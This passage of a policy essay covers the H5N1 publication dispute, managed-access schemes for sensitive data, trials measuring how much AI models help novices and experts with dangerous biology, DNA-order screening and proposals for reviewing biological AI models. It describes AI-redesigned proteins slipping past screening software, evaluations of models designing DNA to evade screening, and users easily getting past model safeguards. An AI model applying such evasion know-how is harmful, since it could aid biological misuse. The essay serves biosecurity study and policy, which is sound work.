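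Under the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries that share samples of flu viruses expect a share in the benefits of the research. If the United States had given the H5N1 results only to a few selected people, some of those countries might have concluded that it had broken the agreement and stopped sending samples. In February 2012 the WHO brought together a small group of flu and public-health experts, who favoured publishing both papers in full. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reports that they considered redaction unviable for these two papers, partly because a system of restricted access would be difficult to set up and regulate quickly.

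NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority thought the revised text would not help anyone do harm in the near term, that it might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They also doubted its benefit, because existing surveillance was too slow to spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

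People involved have given different reasons for the reversal. NSABB emphasised the new information. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, as saying that officials "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international channel for sharing the details and no agency was willing to take on the job. Both reasons probably mattered, but the board never said how much weight it gave each. It had not given up on withholding, however. The same document predicts that findings unfit for wide release will appear "in the very near future" and urges the government to build a system of controlled access quickly. The episode therefore does little to show that redaction is wrong in principle, but it does suggest that an access system has to be in place before a paper needs it.

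*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication, and its editors announced that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers. The editors of *Science* instead supported an international system for sharing sensitive results with people who needed to know them.

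### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. Many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper but had no law that let them do so directly. According to slides on the case from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), an export licence was the only option the government could see. European Union rules require a licence to export certain sensitive technology, including information, but exempt fundamental research. Fouchier argued that his work was fundamental. According to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he published without a licence. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

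Murdock and Koepsell note that this demand delayed the paper and complicated the American redaction plan. Sending the omitted methods to approved readers abroad would presumably have counted as an export too.

Erasmus went to court to challenge the principle that scientists need an export licence to publish. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the ruling meant that similar Dutch studies would need permits in future. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. It held that there had never been a case to decide, because Erasmus had asked for a licence and received one.

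Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had helped develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, told The Trench that the appeal court's annulment left open whether the research was fundamental and whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Most people assumed that the requirement still stood, and that a scientist who wanted to contest it should sue before applying for a licence. Van der Bruggen also said that export law fits publication badly. In principle, a paper in a Dutch journal for Dutch readers would need no licence, but it could spread worldwide within minutes. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult during a project. The government rejected this in 2014, saying that its own export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

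### A paper with a waiting room

A later study showed that a system of approved readers can work when the authors plan for it. Companies that make custom DNA use software to check whether an order contains a known hazard, such as the gene for a toxin. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft began a confidential project with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations to test this software against proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Some of the redesigned proteins got past the software in computer-based tests.

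Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, describes how the group borrowed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw keep it quiet until a fix is available. The group spent ten months studying the weakness and developing fixes with the makers of the software, and did not publish in *Science* until October 2025, when the fixes were in wide use. Even with the fixes, an average of 3% of potentially dangerous sequences still got through across four common screening tools, according to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*.

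The researchers therefore combined delay with restricted access. The published paper reports the findings, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. Applicants for this material tell IBBIS their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant work.

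The material is divided into tiers by hazard, so approved users may receive only some of it. Low-risk summaries are in the lowest tier, sensitive technical data are above them, and the most critical software is in the top tier. Before receiving any material, approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme indefinitely. Microsoft believes that *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse such a scheme.

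This arrangement settles most of the questions that officials could not resolve in 2012. An organisation holds the material, a committee judges applicants, a contract binds them, and there is money to keep the system going. But the authors had an easier case. They proposed the restrictions themselves and had two years to work them out, and nobody had announced the result at a conference. They did their research on computers, so no country could complain that its virus samples had led to findings it was not allowed to read. The withheld information should also become somewhat less useful as screening software improves, unlike a method for changing a virus.

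Live Science describes IBBIS as a neutral third party, but it receives Microsoft's endowment, and one of its researchers, Tessa Alexanian, is a co-author of the work. These ties are some reason to want outside scrutiny of its decisions, though the committee has no obvious motive to favour the wrong applicants. The system also relies on people honouring their confidentiality agreements, and a lawsuit cannot retrieve a leaked file. The same group used the system again in July 2026 for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), withholding the supplementary data and directing readers to IBBIS. This second use suggests that the system is practical for them, but it is weaker evidence that a small university laboratory could do the same without a large company to pay for it.

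### The influence of the most cautious reviewer

The Microsoft group also had to decide what to remove, and found this no easier than NSABB had. Horvitz consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that researchers could build on the work, while others wanted to withhold more.

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part in the project, described the review at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). He said that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their personal tolerance for risk. The least tolerant reviewers could have an outsized influence, because information is removed from a paper until every reviewer is satisfied.

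Under that procedure, each reviewer can in effect veto any passage, so adding a reviewer can lengthen the list of cuts but not shorten it. In the H5N1 case, NSABB voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the substance of Fouchier's paper. If all 18 voting members had needed to agree, the six dissenters would have blocked that recommendation.

Evidence might settle such disagreements, but Diggans pointed out that it is hard to get, because nobody can responsibly make a suspect protein to see whether it would be a good weapon. Diggans therefore wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and more formal norms about which ones are significant. At the same workshop, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the protein model ESM3, said that its outside reviewers had reached agreement fairly easily. The company had told them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. The two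 groups were reviewing different things, so the comparison proves little, but the clear instructions probably helped. However, reviewers who look only for immediate risks may miss a danger that develops slowly.

### Papers and generated answers

A journal's reviewers can read a whole paper before it is published. NSABB could go through Fouchier's manuscript, request changes and specify what the final version should leave out. An AI system, however, writes each answer when a user asks for it, so the developer's rules apply to answers that no reviewer has seen.

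A paper is the same for every reader, so someone who gets stuck on a redacted one has to find the missing step elsewhere or work it out alone. An AI system can help that person troubleshoot and might suggest its own version of the missing step. Redaction may therefore protect less than it did in 2012. Reviewers assessing a redacted paper now have to consider what a reader could do with the paper and an AI system together.

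If a journal wrongly cuts a method, the harm is mostly limited to one line of research. A bad rule set by an AI developer affects everyone who asks the kind of question it covers until the developer changes it. Developers can do this at any time, as Anthropic did when it narrowed the biology block on Claude Fable 5.

Redaction is also easier to notice than a deliberately vague answer from an AI system. The 2025 *Science* paper states that material is missing and where to apply for it, so other scientists can judge whether the omission is reasonable. A person who gets a vague answer may not realise that there was a better one. However, redaction harms science in a way that an AI system's refusal usually does not, because other researchers need the methods to check whether a published result is true. A refusal mainly holds up the person who asked.

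A company that runs an AI system has a clear advantage over a journal or an archive because it can monitor how people use the system after it grants access. IBBIS hands over its files and then relies on the agreement. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program*, an example of verified access, allows its models to give selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas. The models still block help with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) makes the same argument for biological design tools, since an organisation that controls access to a tool can also oversee its use. The drawback is that a company may see much of a laboratory's unpublished work.

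An open-weight model, like a published paper, cannot be recalled after release. The model can also keep producing new answers, and often no journal has reviewed it. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin-Madison told a National Academies workshop that many people who build biological AI tools do not care about publishing papers and have "completely sidestepped this entire process". They put their models on their own websites, where no journal editor can ask them to delay release or remove information.

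## How much an AI answer adds to what a person could already do

Refusing to answer a biologist's question prevents harm only if the answer would have made a difference. This difference, called uplift, is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other sources available to them. Nobody can attempt a task for the first time both with and without help, so researchers measure uplift by giving the system to one of two similar groups and comparing their results.

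Suppose *p* is a person's chance of success with other sources alone, and *q* is the chance with the AI system as well. Uplift can mean the difference, *q* − *p*, or the ratio, *q*/*p*. Most trials report a ratio. A ratio of four could be a rise from 20% to 80%, or from one in a million to four in a million, so it is a poor measure of danger unless *p* is also known. Risk also need not rise in proportion to uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents linked a fivefold uplift for novices to a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

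Uplift also depends on who receives the help. A novice may need basic knowledge that any biology graduate has, while a trained virologist may need only one piece of knowledge from a neighbouring field. Anthropic uses two thresholds that roughly follow this division. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

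### The argument for withholding

The case for withholding a biological method rests on four claims:

1. Some people who want to cause harm are held back by not having the method.
2. An AI system can supply it in a form they can use.
3. They could not get it as easily elsewhere.
4. Withholding it keeps it from them.

If any of these four claims is false, a refusal inconveniences legitimate researchers without protecting anyone. Uplift trials can provide evidence about the first three, but they cannot settle the fourth, which depends on how well each developer's restrictions work.

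### The early trials and the sceptics

The first studies tested whether language models helped people write a plan for an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024) reviewed four of these studies.

| Study | Participants | Internet-only comparison | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students without scientific training | No | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and others | Possible uplift |
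| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | Models from summer 2023 | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates | Yes | GPT-4 | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | Claude 3 | "Minor uplift", of unclear significance |

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. Their criticisms of the studies included small samples, the few details published by developers, and the lack of a comparison group in the study that reported the most alarming result. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had also taken part in two of the four studies.

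Peppin and colleagues also criticised the threat model, the account of how AI would lead to harm, for stopping too early. Someone who has information about a pathogen must still obtain materials, produce the agent in a laboratory, test it and release it. They knew of no study linking better access to information with success at any of these later steps, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They wanted researchers to analyse the whole process, and policymakers to focus on models built or adapted for biology.

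This was a fair account of the evidence at the time, but the evidence could not show that AI was harmless. RAND's trial had 45 participants in 15 teams, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. Peppin and colleagues acknowledged that more capable models might change this assessment.

Developers meanwhile adopted a different burden of proof from Peppin and colleagues, who wanted good evidence of a danger before policy was built around it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with a basic scientific education. Better trials can narrow this disagreement, but people will still differ over what to do while the trials are inconclusive.

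### Whether AI can supply the method

By 2025, models were beating specialists on written tests of practical knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in experiments, and many of its questions include images. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even though they answered questions in their own specialities. On the version with images, experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026.

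Other tests require models to carry out work as well as answer questions. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or exceeded human experts on tasks that combined biology with software. OpenAI's o4-mini also wrote a protocol and ran it on a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA.

Tests of a model alone do not measure uplift, because a novice might not know what to ask or might fail to notice a wrong answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use only the internet with novices who also had mid-2025 models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The 57 participants worked on computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

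Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work in the study, everyone knew which group they were in, and a few participants found some of the questions online. These weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

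The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether non-experts could write a workable protocol for recreating a virus. They were almost five times as likely to succeed with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's report on the December 2025 result, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI tested this in a real laboratory, so the finding is stronger evidence than a score awarded by readers. But success at writing a protocol does not show that a non-expert could carry it out.

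The evidence for uplift in planning is mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights on planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some planned with a search engine, some used a model from the start, and others used the model to revise a plan they had already written. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them.

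Some instructions from the model that Amazon tested before release were as good as an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions without measurably improving a non-expert's biological plan. This result applies to the model tested, and other models may be more capable in biology.

### Whether the method is the bottleneck

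Researchers have to test people in a laboratory to find out whether better instructions lead to better laboratory work. The earliest trials were very small. In one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2025, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Some had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the others had only the internet. The AI group appeared to do slightly better, but with ten people the difference could easily have been due to chance.

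*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run by the research organisation Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The five tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a non-pathogenic virus used in gene therapy. The researchers told participants what to achieve and left them to work out how.

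Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five with the internet but no AI (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% successfully grew human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

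That range runs from a moderate reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help.

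The trial also left out some obstacles that an attacker would face. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could work only during study hours, and a determined person could spend longer than eight weeks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI outside the laboratory. It recommends repeating them every six months, because a rigorous trial takes much longer than the interval between model releases.

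### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

One explanation for the low success rate is that the work depends on tacit knowledge. People learn to keep cells free of contamination, or to notice when they are unhealthy, largely by watching and practising. Two findings from the Active Site trial fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group also came to think the models less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

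*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the main barrier was a lack of tacit knowledge, which a better chatbot would not fix. The analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examined participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, including recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Some novices may therefore have failed because they followed bad instructions that a newer model could have corrected. Nobody can tell from the old conversations how many more would have succeeded, since the participants would still have had to do the work by hand.

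*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience is a poor safeguard. The Active Site trial gives this some support. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for people without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. But almost no one completed the rest of the sequence, with or without AI, so the argument depends heavily on which skills an attacker would need.

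Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also reject the reliance on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a motivated amateur can sometimes learn difficult practical work alone. However, it involved chemistry rather than biology, and a single success does not indicate how many others tried and failed.

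Public-health writers have tended to put more weight on the physical work. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina accepts that AI can speed up tasks that once took years of training. But she argues that AI mainly helps with knowledge, and that growing, modifying and handling dangerous pathogens will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Among the big unanswered questions, she lists how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is skill, equipment and time.

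Developers are beginning to test models on the messy parts of routine laboratory work, such as failed experiments and ambiguous images, which older tests may miss. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. A model that does well on these tasks could give some of the advice that a supervisor normally gives in the lab. Only another trial with people would show whether novices could use that advice.

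### Trained scientists

People who already have laboratory skills may gain more from AI than novices do. Chan and colleagues suggest that even basic university training helps, because it lets users ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by an average of 0.88 points out of ten for biologists with doctorates and 0.25 for students, although neither gain was statistically significant.

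Anthropic ran a more demanding test before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave biologists with doctoral-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

Anthropic reported that the 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 fatal mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. But none of the Mythos group's protocols was workable, since even the best contained two fatal mistakes. Anthropic cautioned that even a perfect document would be difficult to carry out.

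As part of the June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

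The exercise tested whether a generalist with AI could match a specialist with AI. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift directly, and the only evidence about working without AI was the graders' estimate. In a similar exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, with five biologists, specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With so few teams, one unusually good or bad team can change the ranking. In both exercises, generalists came close to specialists on a difficult planning task.

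Five teams of three tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5, and none produced a plan free of critical gaps. The teams said the model helped least with acquiring materials and producing the agent. Anthropic decided that the model did not meet the company's higher threshold because it rarely produced new ideas and was poor at judging plans. The company called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team.

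That decision depends largely on the opinions of a few people. MCNAIR pointed out in a review of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three assessed help with chemical weapons. Two of those three compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it zero for uplift. Biology experts gave it a median of two out of four, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields.

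Larger trials with trained scientists would help, especially in a laboratory, because the Los Alamos and Active Site trials both recruited novices. Such trials would be difficult to run, and GovAI expects many of the most important threat models to need much harder study designs. It wants researchers to start piloting trials of how much AI helps experts now, and argues that developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

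### Whether the same help is available elsewhere

In August 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor significant uplift, which it explained as "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". It used this to justify the model's restrictions on biology. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic reported in September that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer be certain of this for its current models.

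The August statement is consistent with the June evaluation, which found that the model could help expert teams even if it could not replace the best specialists. But the announcement included no new trial results, and Anthropic had not tested the model's biological designs in a laboratory. "Anywhere else" is also a stronger claim than most trials can support. Trials usually compare a model with the internet, and their control groups may not use AI at all, but a real attacker refused by one model can try another.

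Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more realistic comparison. Before releasing Beam, the company tested whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with Beam than with Kimi K3, another company's model. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work, and found no statistically significant difference, so it provides little evidence about Beam itself.

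Comparing a model with its competitors makes sense for a developer deciding whether one more release would add to the danger, but it can mislead a government that wants to know how much danger AI has created in total. If five developers each release a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully report that its model adds little, even as the help available to everyone grows.

Past restrictions may also have been too weak to make much difference. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual use despite the models' safeguards. That was in 2025, before Anthropic introduced the much broader restrictions on Fable 5. The claim that an answer is unavailable elsewhere is most plausible for the newest and most capable models, and becomes less plausible as other developers catch up. A developer that withholds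 a method because it is unavailable elsewhere should therefore expect to review the decision regularly.

### Materials as the control point

Some critics argue that controlling materials is better than withholding information, because an attacker must eventually obtain something physical and because such controls leave students and vaccine designers free to ask questions.

The most developed proposal concerns DNA-order screening, in which companies that make custom DNA check each requested sequence for known hazards and confirm that the customer is a legitimate user. If the software finds a worrying match, staff can investigate before the company makes or ships anything. Unlike an AI developer's refusal, this check applies whether the customer planned the work with a restricted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

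Voluntary screening offers limited protection because a careful company cannot control what its competitors sell. In June 2026, AI executives and scientists published an open letter asking for mandatory screening. The request fits the sceptics' emphasis on the physical steps of an attack, although many of the sceptics doubt the executives' warnings about AI. A mandate would place most of the direct cost on DNA companies and their customers, but companies that already screen might welcome a rule that binds their competitors.

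Mandatory screening would not stop someone who already has access to a dangerous organism, such as an insider at a laboratory. It also works less well on sequences unlike any known hazard, as Microsoft's tests with AI-redesigned proteins showed.

General language models pose a less clear threat to screening. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that would get past screening and work as intended. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic plans to retire the test because a passing design might not work in reality.

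The choice between controlling information and controlling materials also depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that concluded that cutting off both information and materials might stop a lone attacker. A state programme can usually obtain what it needs, so other countries have to deter it. Screening is therefore most useful against novices and small groups, for whom the laboratory evidence of AI uplift is weakest. Expert teams may gain more from AI, but they are also more likely to have materials already, so screening is a poor substitute for restricting the most capable models.

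## Extending review to AI models and their training data

If the most capable models need restrictions, someone must decide which models those are, preferably before anyone can download them. Life-science reviewers already make similar decisions about experiments, and several proposals would extend their methods to AI models and training data.

Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, describe traditional oversight as a series of checks on things that institutions could see. A funder read the proposal, a biosafety committee examined the protocol, a journal could stop the manuscript and a DNA company could screen the order. A dangerous ability in an AI system may lie in its parameters, in a private dataset or in the software that connects it to other tools, where none of these institutions would normally look.

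### A model under the rules for an experiment

Researchers at the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the company TogetherAI trained Evo 2, an open-source biological design tool, on about 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from all domains of life. It learned to predict the next letter in a sequence, and it can estimate the effects of mutations and design new genomes. To review a model like Evo 2 as it would an experiment, a government would need the same five parts: a trigger, something to review, a reviewer, a test and a means of enforcement.

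An experiment usually attracts review because of the organism involved or the result that scientists expect. Neither criterion works well for the AI model Evo 2, which learned from a vast range of organisms and has no single intended result. In October 2023, a US executive order based a reporting requirement on computing instead. Developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations, a measure that is easy to count but only a rough guide to what a model can do. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that some models have since passed that threshold, but the incoming administration revoked the order in January 2025.

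It is also unclear what the committee would read. A protocol describes an experiment from beginning to end, but a released model may have thousands of users, many with purposes its developers never considered, so there is no single experiment to assess.

The usual test depends on what result an expert would expect, but developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that "we don't do a good job of predicting AI capability trends". Trump and colleagues connect this with Collingridge's dilemma, an older idea that people can still steer a technology early on, when they know too little about it, but have lost much of their control by the time they know enough.

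American funders enforce their rules mainly by withdrawing grants, which does not affect developers without federal grants. A penalty also cannot reverse a release. If a university discovers a problem with an experiment, it can stop the work and secure the samples, and a company that hosts its own model can add restrictions or switch it off. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies if a reviewer finds a danger. The decision to release the parameters therefore needs review more than any other, yet the developer often makes it alone. Pannu and colleagues note that academic norms and incentives push researchers to publish both code and parameters.

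Developing better triggers and tests is mostly a technical problem, and scientists have made some progress on it. Enforcement is harder because it requires authority over people who do not depend on federal money, and someone must use that authority before release.

### Where American policy draws the line

The US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research included voluntary guidance on *in silico* research (research done on computers). It encouraged institutions to oversee this research, whoever funded it, if it could produce a model that directly enabled the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. Institutions were supposed to weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly.

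At least one institution took up the suggestion. The Van Andel Institute's *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), the internal policy of an American biomedical research centre, includes a procedure for purely computational dual-use work, though it acknowledges that the federal rules did not require one. One institute's policy is poor evidence of what others did, and the guidance was never properly tested because the executive order of May 2025 overtook the 2024 policy.

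The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 does not prohibit purely computational research, even if researchers use it to design new forms of biological agents. If a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on that work, and doing so would be dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) or potential DGOF, the policy applies as it would to any other experiment.

The exception is computational research that involves an "entity of concern", such as work done in China. The exception depends on who does the research and where, not on how dangerous the research is. A harmless protein-modelling project in China could not receive federal money, while an American group could design a new form of virus on a computer without breaching the ban.

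Universities may still face some paperwork for computational research that is "not prohibited". Federally funded institutions must check all their life-science research, including bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data. Most computational projects would presumably pass the check quickly, because DGOF must be research "with a biological agent" and a computer file is not one.

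In a study published in *Science* in August 2026, a Stanford team used Evo models to design hundreds of candidate bacteriophage genomes, then found in the laboratory that 16 of them worked, according to a Chinese news report, *AI首次从零生成功能性病毒，此类技术带来的生物安全问题不容忽视* (张, 2026). The ban in the July 2026 policy would not apply to the design stage. The laboratory stage would need to be checked against the policy's definition, although these phages, like those in the Lassa vaccine project, would probably fall outside it. If a team instead designed a dangerous animal virus, the policy would first apply when the team proposed to make it.

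There are good reasons to put the boundary there. Computational work cannot itself infect anyone, and the laboratory trials of AI uplift suggest that physical work is still a serious obstacle for novices. Most computational studies are harmless, and they are so quick, cheap and numerous that reviewing all of them would overwhelm committees that have only just taken on new duties. In its April 2025 proposal to Congress, even the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which wants computational research reviewed, described the present risks of combining AI and biotechnology as low.

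The main weakness of this boundary is that the person who designs an agent need not be the person who makes it. A federally funded team could publish a design without proposing laboratory work, and a private company or foreign laboratory could then use it without coming under the policy. Since the policy is meant to prevent information hazards, among other harms, it is hard to see why a design that would be too dangerous as the result of an experiment should escape review because a computer produced it.

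In April 2025 the National Academies brought together 250 people from government, universities, industry and publishing to discuss this kind of computational research. According to its description of the workshop, existing dual-use policies, which focus on physical laboratory work, do not effectively guide the assessment of computational studies' outputs.

The laboratory boundary is therefore reasonable for everyday computational biology but much less so for the release of a powerful model. The U.S. Government policy's only provision for models is a group that OSTP, the White House science office, is to set up to follow AI and biology. The group has no deadline and no power to stop a release. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years, so the government could leave the boundary unchanged until July 2030.

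### Testing models for capabilities of concern

Pannu and colleagues propose reviewing what a model can do, using categories that biologists have spent decades developing. For example, dual-use reviewers ask whether an experiment might make a pathogen spread more easily. Reviewers of a model would ask whether it can predict or design such a change. Pannu and colleagues call this kind of ability a "capability of concern".

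One process for reviewing AI models begins with scientists deciding which capabilities matter most, starting with those that could help cause a pandemic in people or a similar event among animals or plants. They then design a test for each capability that suits the type of model. Written questions work for a chatbot but not for a genome model, which produces genetic sequences instead of sentences. Before testing begins, developers and governments agree on what score would represent an unacceptable risk and what would happen if a model reached it. The developer might have to remove data, limit access to approved users or submit the model to a government assessment of its risks and benefits. The tests take place before release, while these measures can still work.

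The tests would not be tied to particular pathogens. Pannu and colleagues accept that lists give clear rules, but argue that they create a false sense of security when biologists can combine parts from many organisms. The July 2026 policy no longer uses a list of agents, for much the same reason, so a government that adopted these tests could use similar criteria for experiments and models.

Scientists can be sure a biological design works only by making and testing it, which could create the hazard they want to avoid. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use a harmless task to estimate performance on a dangerous one. Developers can also reuse tests they already run. ESM3's developers compared versions of the model trained with and without data on worrying viral proteins, using an existing benchmark of how well models predict the effects of mutations.

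The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommends wider use of this approach because developers know the benchmarks and already have a reason to run them. However, a high score can show only that a model has an ability. A model that is good at predicting how a virus might evade a vaccine would score highly whether its user wanted to update the vaccine or defeat it, so people must still decide whether the benefits justify releasing it.

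Many of the dangers were also hypothetical when Pannu and colleagues wrote in 2025. Scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the AI capabilities that the paper gave as examples. Pannu and colleagues anticipated this concern, pointing out that measurement is neutral and that if most models fail the tests, biosecurity experts will have learned something useful and can leave those models alone.

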